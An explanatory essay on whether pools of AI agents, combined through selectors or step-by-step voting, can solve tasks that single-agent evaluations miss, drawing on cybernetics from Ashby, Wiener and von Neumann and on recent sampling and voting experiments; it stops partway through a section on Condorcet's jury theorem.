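# Can a pool of limited AI agents do what no single-model evaluation shows? Distributed intelligence in cybernetics as a test case

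## What a solo evaluation measures and what cybernetics means by a system

Distributed intelligence is the ability of a group of limited parts to solve problems that the parts do not solve separately. Ant colonies and brains are the usual examples. Pools of AI agents are a newer one, as developers increasingly assign many agents to a single job and let them share tasks, messages and results. Most tests of AI ability evaluate one agent at a time, so anyone who relies on them to judge what a model can do, or how dangerous it might be, needs to know whether a group could do more. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, began studying the theoretical side of this question in the 1940s, long before AI agents existed.

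### Models, agents and pools

A model is a trained AI system that turns input into output. The models discussed here are language models, which work mostly with text. On its own, a model does nothing between requests. For longer tasks, developers surround it with a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools (such as a web browser or a terminal for running code), a memory, and a loop in which each output leads to an action whose result becomes new input. An agent is one running instance of a model with its instructions, memory and tools, acting in steps towards a task. Ten agents can run on the same model at once, and they start to behave differently as soon as chance or different instructions lead them to different inputs. *Agents and Cybernetics*, an online overview of the field's history, also treats the single run as the agent, rather than the stored numbers that make up the model.

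A pool is several agents working on one task, plus some way of combining their outputs. The agents don't need to communicate. For example, ten agents that attempt the same proof separately form a pool if a proof checker then picks out a valid attempt.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of tokens an agent processes is a rough measure of the computation it has used. An agent's context window is the largest amount of text it can take into account at once.

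A solo evaluation tests what one agent, built on one model, achieves on a set of tasks. The evaluator collects tasks that have a scoring rule, such as programming problems with hidden tests. They then choose a scaffold, set the number of attempts and a budget in tokens, time or money, and run the agent. The score is usually the share of tasks solved. Developers include these scores in system cards, the reports they publish with new models.

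Evaluators use an agent's score to infer what the underlying model can do. Success is good evidence that the model can do the task, unless the answers had leaked into its training data. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the agent may have run out of budget, lacked a tool, or had bad luck on its one attempt. Evaluators try to rule out such explanations through elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, but they can never try everything. A failure shows only that one agent, with one scaffold and one budget, did not solve the task in a given number of attempts. Any stronger conclusion is a guess about untested conditions, such as working in a pool of agents.

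### Three claims in one question

The claim that a pool can do what no solo evaluation shows may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. An invented example helps distinguish them. An agent gets one attempt at each of 100 tasks, with a million tokens per attempt, and solves 40. Ten copies of the agent, each with a million tokens per task, solve 55 between them, and a reliable checker picks out the correct answers.

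The weakest claim is that the pool succeeds where a member failed under test conditions. The invented pool supports this with at least fifteen tasks, though one would be enough if the result were repeatable. Leonard and Levin (2022), in *Collective intelligence as a public good*, measure collective intelligence as the difference between what a group achieves and what its members achieve on their own. The difference can be all or nothing, as when a group carries an object too large for any individual, or a matter of degree, as when a group spots threats more often. They also want the measure to account for the resources used, such as attention and energy. For agents the obvious resource is tokens, and the invented pool used ten times as many to complete its fifteen extra tasks.

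A more demanding claim is that the pool beats its best member when both have the same total budget. Testing this requires giving a single agent all ten million tokens per task. If that agent solves 60 tasks, the pool's 55 came from using more tokens, and a solo evaluation with a bigger budget would have revealed as much or more. When a pool mixes different models, the comparison has to be with its best member, because almost any sensible combination looks good beside the average one. A pool that does better than its best member does alone shows strong synergy, and the equal-budget claim adds the requirement that it do so without extra computation.

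The remaining claim is that nobody could have predicted the pool's performance from its members' scores. To support it, someone would have to state a rule for computing the pool's score and record the prediction before the pool runs, since surprise after the fact is weak evidence. The result would then have to fall outside the margin of error, preferably many times and with the best rules available.

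If an agent scores 40 out of 100, a pool of ten copies could solve anywhere from 40 to about 99 of the tasks. If the agent solves the same 40 tasks every time and never solves the other 60, the pool will also solve 40. If it instead has a 40% chance on every task and its attempts are independent, the chance that all ten copies fail on a given task is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so the pool should solve about 99. An evaluator who recorded how often the agent solves each task could predict the pool's result much more closely than someone who has only the published score.

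A pool could also do unexpectedly worse than any of its members if they pass their mistakes to one another. That result would support the claim about prediction and count against the other two claims.

Which claim matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator asking whether a dangerous task is out of reach has reason to worry as soon as a pool succeeds where a member failed, since a well-funded attacker will not care that a single agent could have done it for the same money. Finding out whether coordination itself contributes anything requires the equal-budget comparison.

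### Feedback, and goals without minds

Cybernetics grew partly out of a Second World War weapons project in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, meaning action that reduces the gap between a current state and a target state. In a short paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because signals from the goal must at some point come back and correct the action.

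The thermostat is the standard example. It measures the temperature, compares it with a setting, and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. A goal in this sense is a state that a system acts to reach and to hold against disturbance, and the definition does not require awareness. An agent that runs a test suite, reads the failures, edits the code and runs the suite again fits this definition, because it acts to reach a state in which no test fails.

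In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the field's best-known textbook, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby says that feedback is present when two parts each affect the other. Two such parts form one circuit. Four parts that all affect one another form twenty, and Ashby says that even full knowledge of all twenty does not give complete information about the whole. Five parts would form 84. This growth makes it hard to understand a pool of agents in free conversation by tracing who influenced whom.

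### A system is what an observer lists

Ashby begins his explanation of what a system is with a pendulum 40 cm long. An experimenter pulls it 30° to one side, lets go, and records its angle every quarter of a second: 30°, then 10°, then 24° on the other side. The experimenter then holds it at 10° and lets go again, and a quarter of a second later it is at 3°. Because 10° has led to two different angles, the angle alone is not enough to predict the next one. Recording the mass of the bob as well does not help, but recording the angular velocity does, because each state, now an angle and a velocity together, has exactly one successor.

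For Ashby, a system is "a list of variables" chosen by the observer, not the object itself. The pendulum also has a temperature, a chemical composition, a film of moisture and many other properties, and no one studies them all. The observer can test the choice by checking whether the listed variables make the behaviour predictable. For a roulette wheel or a language model, the most one can ask is that they make its probabilities predictable.

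Two observers may also use different lists for the same object and reach different conclusions that are both correct. Ashby describes a machine with five states that always ends in a repeating cycle. An observer who cannot tell some of the states apart, and so sees only two, sees the same machine move from one to the other and stay there.

An AI evaluator is in the position of these observers. One agent that attempts a problem ten times in a row, with its memory wiped after each attempt, performs the same computation as ten isolated agents working side by side. An evaluator may call the first arrangement one system and the second a pool, but nothing in the computation requires that distinction. Similarly, suppose a research assistant uses one model call to make a plan, five to search in parallel and another to write the answer. The customer sees one system, while the engineer who built it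 sees a pool of seven. If the evaluator tested the whole product, the score already includes whatever pooling adds, so a solo evaluation hasn't missed it. *Multiscale integration* takes a similar view of organisms, in which the boundaries of cognitive systems are nested and the relevant one depends on the investigation.

A claim that a pool outperforms its members means little until "member" is defined. It helps to state which calls, tools and memory stores fall inside the boundary, and their budget.

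Leaving part of a system out of its definition can make its behavior puzzling. Ashby imagined two observers of a machine made of two parts. The observer who sees both parts can predict the machine from its present state, while the one who sees only one part has to look back at earlier inputs, and so concludes that the machine has a memory. Ashby sided with neither, since they are describing different systems. Evaluators would disagree in the same way about agents that write to a shared file. Someone who watches one agent and ignores the file will find that the same request gets different answers on different days. Counting the file as part of the system would explain much of that variation.

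Ashby argues that knowing how each part behaves is not enough to predict the behaviour of the whole, because the same parts can be joined in different ways. But if the observer knows how the parts are connected and how each responds to every input the others might give it, the observer can predict the whole, and nothing new emerges. On this view, people call a property "emergent" when they have predicted wrongly from incomplete knowledge. Ashby's example is rubber. Chemists spent years looking for whatever made the rubber molecule contract, but a single molecule does not contract. A stretched band shortens because its many molecules jostle one another out of their stretched positions.

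By that standard, a solo score gives evaluators very little knowledge of an agent. It reduces the agent's behaviour to one number, and the only inputs behind it are task descriptions and the results of the agent's own actions. An agent tested alone never receives another agent's half-finished work or a confident but wrong message, and those are the inputs that would determine how it behaves in a pool. It would be surprising if solo scores alone predicted pool behaviour well. The claim worth debating is that pools stay unpredictable even after evaluators have observed the members under the conditions a pool creates.

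### Is all intelligence collective?

If the observer draws the boundary, one might go further and deny that there are any solo intelligences. In *All intelligence is collective intelligence*, Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues (2023) argue this by elimination. They examine insect colonies, multicellular bodies, brains, pairs of people, cultures and biological evolution, and find that interactions among many parts explain most of the intelligence at each level. They then ask what "individual intelligence" could still describe if this is true at every level.

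The brain is harder to see as a collective, but Falandays and colleagues give three reasons for treating it as one. First, a developing brain produces too many neurons, and competition for input prunes the surplus. Second, brain regions form temporary networks to suit the task, with no central executive choosing which regions take part. Third, the match between particular neurons and particular stimuli can change over days or weeks while an animal continues to run a familiar maze without trouble. The paper also cites an experiment by Kagan and colleagues in which cultures of rodent and human brain cells, wired to the video game *Pong*, improved after as little as five minutes. This evidence makes it hard to locate intelligence in any single part of the brain, though it doesn't prove that the brain is only a collective.

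Falandays and colleagues present this as a practical stance, not a doctrine about what exists, and they are willing to speak of individual intelligence where that is useful. They treat individual and collective as two ends of a scale, with a system's place on it depending on how much its parts rely on one another. For AI, the difference between an agent and a pool would then be one of degree, which is roughly what Ashby's definition implies too.

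Michael Levin, a developmental biologist (not the Levin who wrote with Leonard), is more interested in what the parts gain by joining together. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) defines an individual by the goals it can pursue, using "goal" in the sense that a thermostat has one. Each individual has a "cognitive light cone", a boundary in space and time beyond which it can neither measure events nor try to affect them. A tick's cone is tiny. A dog remembers a good deal but cannot act on what will happen in two weeks or several miles away, while people make plans decades ahead.

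Cells that communicate can pursue goals far larger than a cell. An axolotl regrows a severed limb from wherever it was cut, and growth stops when the limb is complete. When experimenters put a tadpole's facial organs in the wrong places, the organs move along unusual routes until the arrangement is right, so the tadpole still develops into a frog with a largely normal face. Limb length and facial layout don't exist at the scale of one cell. In Levin's account, the network of cells holds the target, partly through electrical signals between neighbours.

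Cancer is the same process in reverse. A cell that loses contact with the network goes back to the goals of a single-celled organism, which are to multiply and to move to wherever food is plentiful. Levin cites experiments in which changing the voltage of one group of cells turned pigment cells cancerous in genetically normal tadpoles, and others in which the opposite change prevented tumours that cancer genes would normally have caused. These experiments are good evidence that what cells work towards depends on communication among them as well as on the condition of each cell. The talk of "selves" with "concerns" is an interpretation, and one can accept the experiments without it.

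A pool of agents could show something similar. Agents could work on a program far too large for any one agent's context window, each repairing one failing test, until no failures remain. No agent would ever have seen the whole program at once. The comparison with cells is imperfect in one respect, because no cell contains a description of the limb, whereas any agent can read a goal as short as "make all the tests pass". The state of the work, rather than the goal, is too large for a single agent.

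### The objection that the word stops sorting

If ant colonies, tissues, brains, markets and evolution all have collective intelligence, calling a system intelligent may no longer help anyone judge which systems to expect more from. Philosophers have debated a similar problem, whether bacteria and plants have cognition. In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims discusses Fred Adams's 2018 objection that a concept of cognition broad enough to cover bacteria is too broad to explain anything. Adams wanted a sharp line and limited cognition to states with conceptual content, which bacteria lack. Sims replies with a scale on which systems differ in how far into the future their internal states can reach and guide behaviour. Sims adds that even if every organism has some cognition, it does not follow that everything an organism does is cognition.

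Falandays and colleagues could give the same reply, and they begin to. Their list of dimensions on which collectives differ includes the interdependence of the parts, the speed at which information passes between them, the structure of the network, and how long the members resist consensus. One could measure these in a pool of agents, but the list provides no units and no way to tell whether one system is more intelligent than another.

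*Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) scores a system by dividing the resources random search would need to find a solution by the resources the system needs, then taking the base-10 logarithm of that ratio. A system that needs a thousand steps where random search needs a million scores 3, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. The score distinguishes cases, at least where we can define the space of possible solutions and estimate what random search would need, which is far easier for a maze than for a research project.

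The objection therefore weakens the slogan much more than the measurements. Even if every agent is already a collective, ten agents together may solve no more than one agent does. Leonard and Levin's difference would then be zero before costs are subtracted and negative afterward.

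## Many attempts and a way to choose among them

The simplest pool is a set of agents that attempt the same problem without communicating, plus a selector that picks out the good results. The selector may be a proof checker, a test suite or another model acting as a judge. By 1956 cyberneticians had described both how many different responses a system needs and how choosing among responses can solve problems.

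### Requisite variety

Ashby explains the need for different responses through a game played on a table of outcomes. Player D, for disturbance, picks a row. Player R, for regulator, sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. R wants the same outcome whatever D does. Suppose no outcome appears twice in any column, so one response never gives the same outcome against two disturbances. To keep the outcome constant, R must then change column whenever D changes row, which is impossible with fewer columns than rows. With r rows and c columns, R cannot hold the number of different outcomes below r/c. Against eight disturbances, R with two responses cannot get below four outcomes, and needs at least eight responses to hold the outcome constant.

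Ashby's word for the number of distinguishable states a system can take is variety. Counting it as a logarithm turns the division into a subtraction:

V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(regulator)

In the example, the bound is 3 minus 1, or 2 bits, which means four outcomes. This bound is the law of requisite variety. A press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in distance and light needs a camera with at least twenty settings. The law is a theorem about tables, so no experiment can overturn it, but it depends on the condition about columns. Where one response deals with several disturbances, R can manage with fewer responses, and Ashby gives a weaker bound for that case.

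Pooling can multiply variety. If each of n agents has k possible responses, the pool has up to k^n joint responses, so three agents with ten responses each have up to 1,000. If all three always respond alike, they have only ten, and two of the agents are redundant. How much the extra variety helps depends on the job. When each agent sets one part of a machine, the pool can use all 1,000 combinations. When a selector submits a single answer, that answer is still one of ten, but the selector can choose from up to three candidates instead of one. In both cases the law gives only the minimum variety needed, because a pool may have many different responses without having the right one.

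### Problem solving as selection

At the end of the same book, Ashby argues that problem solving is largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of appropriate selection. Solving a puzzle can mean selecting one number out of all numbers, or one line out of all possible lines through a pattern of dots. The fall in variety measures the amount of selection. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes log₂ 52, or 5.7 bits, so someone who has made a 2-bit choice and then a 3-bit choice still needs another 0.7 bits.

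Because choices add up in this way, a weak selector can achieve a lot if something else does part of the selecting. Ashby compares this to a crane, whose driver only moves a handle while an engine supplies the power. People can similarly amplify their power of selection, and if intellectual power is power of selection, they can amplify their intellectual power too.

Ashby developed the idea in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", an essay published the same year in the collection *Automata Studies*. TIME's *Science* column quoted the essay's starting point, the common remark that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers". If so, generating answers is easy, and all the difficulty lies in choosing among them. The book describes selection by veto, in which one part of a machine rejects each state of another part until an acceptable one turns up.

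The sequence must be impractically long, because a random string of 100 letters matches a particular string only about once in 3 × 10^141 tries. A language model is a far better source of candidates because it has already done most of the selecting. If 2% of its attempts at a problem are right, the selector needs to find one candidate in 50, which takes 5.6 bits, about as much as picking one card from a deck.

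### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, and let k now stand for the number of attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The pool's coverage, or pass@k, is the average of this quantity over a set of tasks. It is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts is right. With a perfect selector, a pool's score equals its coverage.

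A model's solo score reveals little about its coverage. For example, two hypothetical models both score 2%. The even model has a 2% chance of solving each task, while the patchy model has a 4% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per task | Even model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |

A solo evaluation with one attempt per task cannot distinguish these models, and one with ten attempts barely can. Yet with 150 attempts and a perfect selector, one pool solves nearly every task, while the other can never solve more than half.

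*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for a given average score, differences in difficulty between tasks always lower coverage, so putting the average into the formula gives an upper limit. That limit can be far above the actual coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would cover 96% of them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses the model's success rate on each problem and calculates coverage of 61%. Coverage is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

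Such hard problems also explain why coverage keeps rising slowly over thousands of attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that, on mathematics problems, the chance of failing every attempt at any one problem shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over many problems can shrink much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts, because the easy problems are solved early and a few with tiny success rates account for most of the remaining failures. If the power is one half, for example, halving the remaining failures takes four times as many attempts.

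A higher solo score doesn't guarantee a better pool. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) compares models before and after further training and warns that the score for one attempt and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts can move in opposite directions. The training would then make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but the model would stop solving others that it used to solve occasionally.

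### With a good selector, and without one

The best-known experiment on repeated attempts, now dated, is *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). It tested the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, whose tasks are real reports of software faults. An attempt succeeds if the repaired program passes a suite of tests. The model solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. The 56% figure measures coverage, because the benchmark's own tests selected the successful attempts. A programmer repairing a new fault would rarely have such tests ready.

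The same researchers also tried to select answers without an answer key. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000, while the accuracy of their best selection method, which relied on voting and a model trained to score answers, rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 attempts, the right answer was almost always among the candidates, but the selector missed it more than half the time. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports the same pattern. Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage from 60.32% to 68.93%, while a trained selector stayed at about 38%.

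Iyengar derives a formula that accounts for this. Suppose that a selector accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, then submits one of the accepted answers at random. The chance that a given attempt is both right and accepted is tp. The chance that the selector accepts it at all, rightly or wrongly, is s = tp + f(1 − p). With N attempts, the pool succeeds with probability

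(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The right-hand factor is the chance that the selector accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. The factor tp/s is the share of accepted answers that are right. More attempts don't raise this share, so the product of the two factors can't exceed it.

The ceiling can be low. If the selector accepts every right answer and only 5% of wrong ones, the even model's score with 150 attempts falls from 95% to 29%, and the patchy model's falls from 50% to 23%. Even with a selector that accepts only 2% of wrong answers, the even model scores about 51%. When right answers are rare, wrong ones far outnumber them, so a high score requires the selector's false acceptance rate to be much lower than the model's success rate.

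A proof checker meets that standard because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. It cannot check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, but for a given statement, a pool's score is essentially its coverage.

Test suites are less dependable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks had tests that gave different results when rerun on the same solution. In CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, the tests rejected supposedly correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems. Accepting wrong solutions does more harm to a large pool than rejecting correct ones, and it happens more often with more capable models. Iyengar compared the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with a stricter later version. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by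 GPT-4o, perhaps because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Evaluators can't assume that a test suite strict enough for one model will be strict enough for its successor.

Systems that generate programs and score them automatically depend on such tests. Brown and colleagues report that AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, was still improving at a million attempts per problem. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for contest problems, using each problem's public tests to choose a program and the full set of tests to grade it. A 64-fold increase in budget raised success from 2.9% to 15.3%. For most of the problems, no model in the experiment wrote a correct program. Bad selection was not the main obstacle, because the public tests rarely accepted a wrong program.

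Models used as judges have a different weakness, which is that they tend to accept the same wrong answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers in Iyengar's mathematics data were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one therefore hardly changed the results on those problems, but it added 4.8 percentage points with 64 attempts on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A judge can also be too strict. When a software agent made only one attempt per task, discarding the patches that a judge rejected cut its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no other attempt to use instead.

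Even so, fallible selectors can recover most of the gain from repeated attempts. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults. One attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks. With eight attempts per task, at least one was correct on 79.0%. Their selector used critics to reject bad candidates and comparators to judge candidates in pairs. Without access to the benchmark's hidden tests, it reached 76.4%, or about four fifths of the possible gain.

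Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that a comparator needs to be right only slightly more than half the time if it can repeat the comparison and its errors are independent. Independence can easily fail, as it did among Iyengar's judges. Repeating a question to judges who share a misconception adds little, but new information can help. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept another model's attempts fixed and let the selector see more of the software project, the selector recovered 40% of the possible gain instead of 24%.

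Without a selector, the pool has to submit a random attempt, so on average it scores the same as one agent. The even model would then score 2%, even though its 150 attempts have 95% coverage. Voting can partly replace a selector when many attempts end in the same short answer, but it fails when the most common answer is wrong.

### What selection cannot supply

Even a perfect method of choosing among attempts fails if every attempt is wrong. Brown and colleagues tested eight models of the Pythia family on CodeContests, with 10,000 attempts per problem, and none solved any of the problems. They suspect that Pythia's training included too little code. Iyengar analysed the results of 175 newer systems on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found 26 tasks that none of them had solved, although many of the systems were built by different teams on different models.

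A run of failures can make a large p implausible, but it does not prove that p is zero. A model that gave every possible text some chance would, like Ashby's random sequence, solve every problem given unlimited attempts. A single failure rules out almost nothing. At the 95% confidence level, ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, 150 with up to 2%, and 10,000 with up to 0.03%. An evaluator who wants to show that a pool could not perform a dangerous task therefore needs many failures on that task, or some other reason to think that success is very unlikely.

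The apparent limit also depends on how the agents produce their attempts. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a method that penalises attempts for resembling one another. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the usual method never solved 61 problems. Coverage of those problems rose to 54% with the penalty. The penalty did not help on problems the model already solved more than about a third of the time. On MATH, coverage of the previously unsolved problems rose by only 17 percentage points. More varied attempts helped most where ordinary repetition kept producing the same failures, as the comparison between k^n and k would suggest, but they did not reliably produce the right answer.

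Selection can also work on parts of a solution. Ashby considers a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values. Testing all 25^50 settings is infeasible, but if each input affects a separate part, and someone can tell when that part is right, at most 1,250 tests are needed. Similarly, if an agent's task has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success, a complete attempt succeeds about once in 1,024 tries, and ten complete attempts have about a 1% chance of producing a success. If the agent instead makes ten attempts at each step, and a perfect selector picks a good one before the next step begins, the chance of finishing is 99% for about the same amount of generation.

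The pool would then produce a complete solution that its members would almost never produce alone, though each step would still have to come from some member. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove a general version of this result for imperfect selectors. The difficult requirement is that the selector must judge unfinished work, which a test suite that runs only on the completed program cannot do.

### Is one model sampled many times a pool?

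Repeated attempts by one model can count as a pool or as a longer solo evaluation, depending on where the observer draws the system's boundary, as with Ashby's systems. Either way, their success does not show that coordination helps, because the agents exchange no information.

The success of such a pool is also fairly easy to predict from a single agent's success rate on each task. Bay and Yearick analysed five sessions in which one small model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly varied between sessions beyond what chance would produce. These rates should therefore hold for a larger pool of copies, although rates too low to measure leave some uncertainty. Schaeffer and colleagues forecast how coverage would grow by fitting a curve to the spread of success rates. In tests on artificial data, their method had about a tenth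 of the error of simply extending the coverage curve.

Adding a different model to a pool helps only if it does better on the tasks that the original model still fails, and models tend to fail on the same tasks. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, which come from different companies, have a correlation of 0.80 across Iyengar's 128 MATH problems. Mixing the two models added 1.6 percentage points, whereas it would have added about 5 if their failures had been independent.

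## Reliable results from unreliable agents

Choosing a good result at each step makes long tasks feasible, but it requires a selector that can judge unfinished work. Voting needs no such selector because it only requires counting answers. If agents are usually right, several of them can do the same step, and the pool keeps the answer that most of them give.

Voting at every step can make a pool of agents much more reliable than any one of them. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps has a 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%, chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. If three agents do every step, make errors independently and carry the majority answer forward, a step fails only when at least two of them are wrong. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³, or about 0.03%, so the chance of completing all 1,000 steps rises to about 74%. With five agents per step, it is 99%. Voting only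 at the end would achieve almost nothing, because all three complete runs would almost certainly contain errors.

This calculation assumes that the counting never fails and that the agents err independently. Early work on redundancy had to give up the first assumption. The second is the bigger problem for pools of language models.

### Machines built from faulty parts

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a dependable machine when every part sometimes fails, including the parts that count votes. The lectures appeared in 1956 in *Automata Studies*, which also contained Ashby's essay on amplifying intelligence. The parts, or "organs", are idealised neurons or relays. Each receives signals on its input lines and either sends a pulse on its output line or does not.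 Each gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others.

Without correction, errors accumulate until the output is unrelated to the input. One of von Neumann's examples is a loop that stores a pulse by circulating it. With ε at 1%, the loop is in the right state 57% of the time after 100 rounds and 51% after 200, which is barely better than chance.

The remedy begins with the majority organ, which has three input lines and repeats whatever at least two of them carry. An engineer can build three copies of a machine, feed them the same data and let a majority organ combine their outputs. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, then at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The organ may also misfire, so its output is wrong with probability

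ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

A long computation repeats this many times, and the error of each stage becomes the η of the next. As long as ε is below 1/6 and the copies start out better than chance, the error settles at a steady level, which is about 10% for an ε of 8%. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error drifts towards one half wherever it started. The result is then no better than chance, and adding more stages of voting cannot help.

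The limit of 1/6 applies only in the most favourable case, where the three inputs should always agree. A working machine also has organs that combine different signals, and their input errors add up. Von Neumann's construction for protecting any network therefore requires ε to be below 0.73%, and it roughly triples the number of organs with each step of the calculation. A calculation of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10^76 organs, more than the estimated number of electrons in the universe.

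Multiplexing, a scheme that needs less hardware, replaces each line with a bundle of lines that carry the same message. If at least 93% of the lines carry a pulse, the bundle means yes. If at most 7% do, it means no, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. When organs combine two bundles line by line, errors from both tend to carry over into the output, so a restoring stage must follow. In its simplest form, this stage splits each line into three, shuffles the copies and takes the majority of each new group of three. If the organs work perfectly, an input with 21% of its lines wrong produces an output with only about 12% wrong. Further passes bring the share close to zero.

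For the type of organ that von Neumann analysed in full, multiplexing works only if ε is below 1.07%. Above that, even an enormous bundle leaves a fixed risk of failure. At lower values, reliability improves very quickly with bundle size. At an ε of 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 lines fails in about 3% of operations, and one of 10,000 lines fails a few times in ten billion. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors, far beyond the technology of the time. Warren McCulloch, another founder of cybernetics, recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than one could expect in a real brain.

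Pools of agents have an advantage here because ordinary software can count their votes and almost never miscounts. Setting ε to zero in the formula leaves 3η² − 2η³, which is smaller than η whenever η is below one half. Agents that are wrong 40% of the time can therefore still gain from voting, whereas the organs in a multiplexed machine have to be right about 99% of the time. A pool loses this advantage if another agent reads the answers and decides among them, since that agent can also make mistakes.

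### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting at every step to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player uses three pegs to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to produce the whole solution themselves did well up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

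Meyerson and colleagues gave each agent a single move to make. Its prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The agent replied with the next move and the resulting position, and both went into the next agent's prompt. No agent saw the earlier history, so its length could not confuse them. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before it answers.

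For each move, the pool kept collecting answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If an agent is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of two votes would give the whole task only about a 35% chance of success, but a lead of three would give it 99.9%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks need only a few votes per step. The cost grows exponentially with the number of moves assigned to each agent, because long sequences rarely match from one agent to the next.

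The researchers used a lead of three and discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since such answers often came from an agent whose reasoning had gone wrong. The pool made every move correctly.

The agents' errors were mostly independent, but not entirely. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, it never failed twice on the same step. If errors were independent, the first two votes in the full task should both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. This happened much more often when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding these answers removed some of the shared errors, but one step still took 18 votes. In the sample answers that got this step wrong, the agents had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so they took disk 14 to be the top disk instead of disk 2. If most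 agents had misread the list this way, more votes would have made failure more certain, and one such step in a million is enough to ruin the task.

The result also depended heavily on a procedure known in advance. Every prompt told the agent to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move had not been of that disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. This procedure fits in a few lines of code, so a single agent allowed to run code could have solved the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can think of one. Because they knew the procedure, they also knew the right answer to every step, and they used those answers to measure error rates and choose the model and the lead. Few long tasks have a known answer for every step. In a preliminary experiment,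 agents did decide for themselves how to break up multiplication problems, and voting raised success to 100% for five-digit numbers and about 95% for six-digit ones, but multiplication also has well-known procedures.

The experiment shows that a pool can succeed where its members fail alone, and by a huge margin. Meyerson and colleagues also claim a "multi-agent advantage", meaning a solution that no single-agent system could reach, but this remains untested because they did not run an equal-budget comparison. The result does not support the idea that pools are unpredictable, since the researchers calculated the necessary lead from the single-step error rate before they began. An evaluator who tested one agent on the complete puzzle would have recorded a score of zero and learned almost nothing about what the pool could do, so the useful measurement was the error rate per step.

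### Voters who share their mistakes

The classic result about voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In it, a group decides between two options by majority, and each voter is right with the same probability, independently of the others. Adding voters makes the group more likely to be right if that probability is above one half, and less likely if it is below. When it is above one half, a large enough group is almost certain to be right. For example, 101 voters with 60% individual accuracy reach about 98% as a group.

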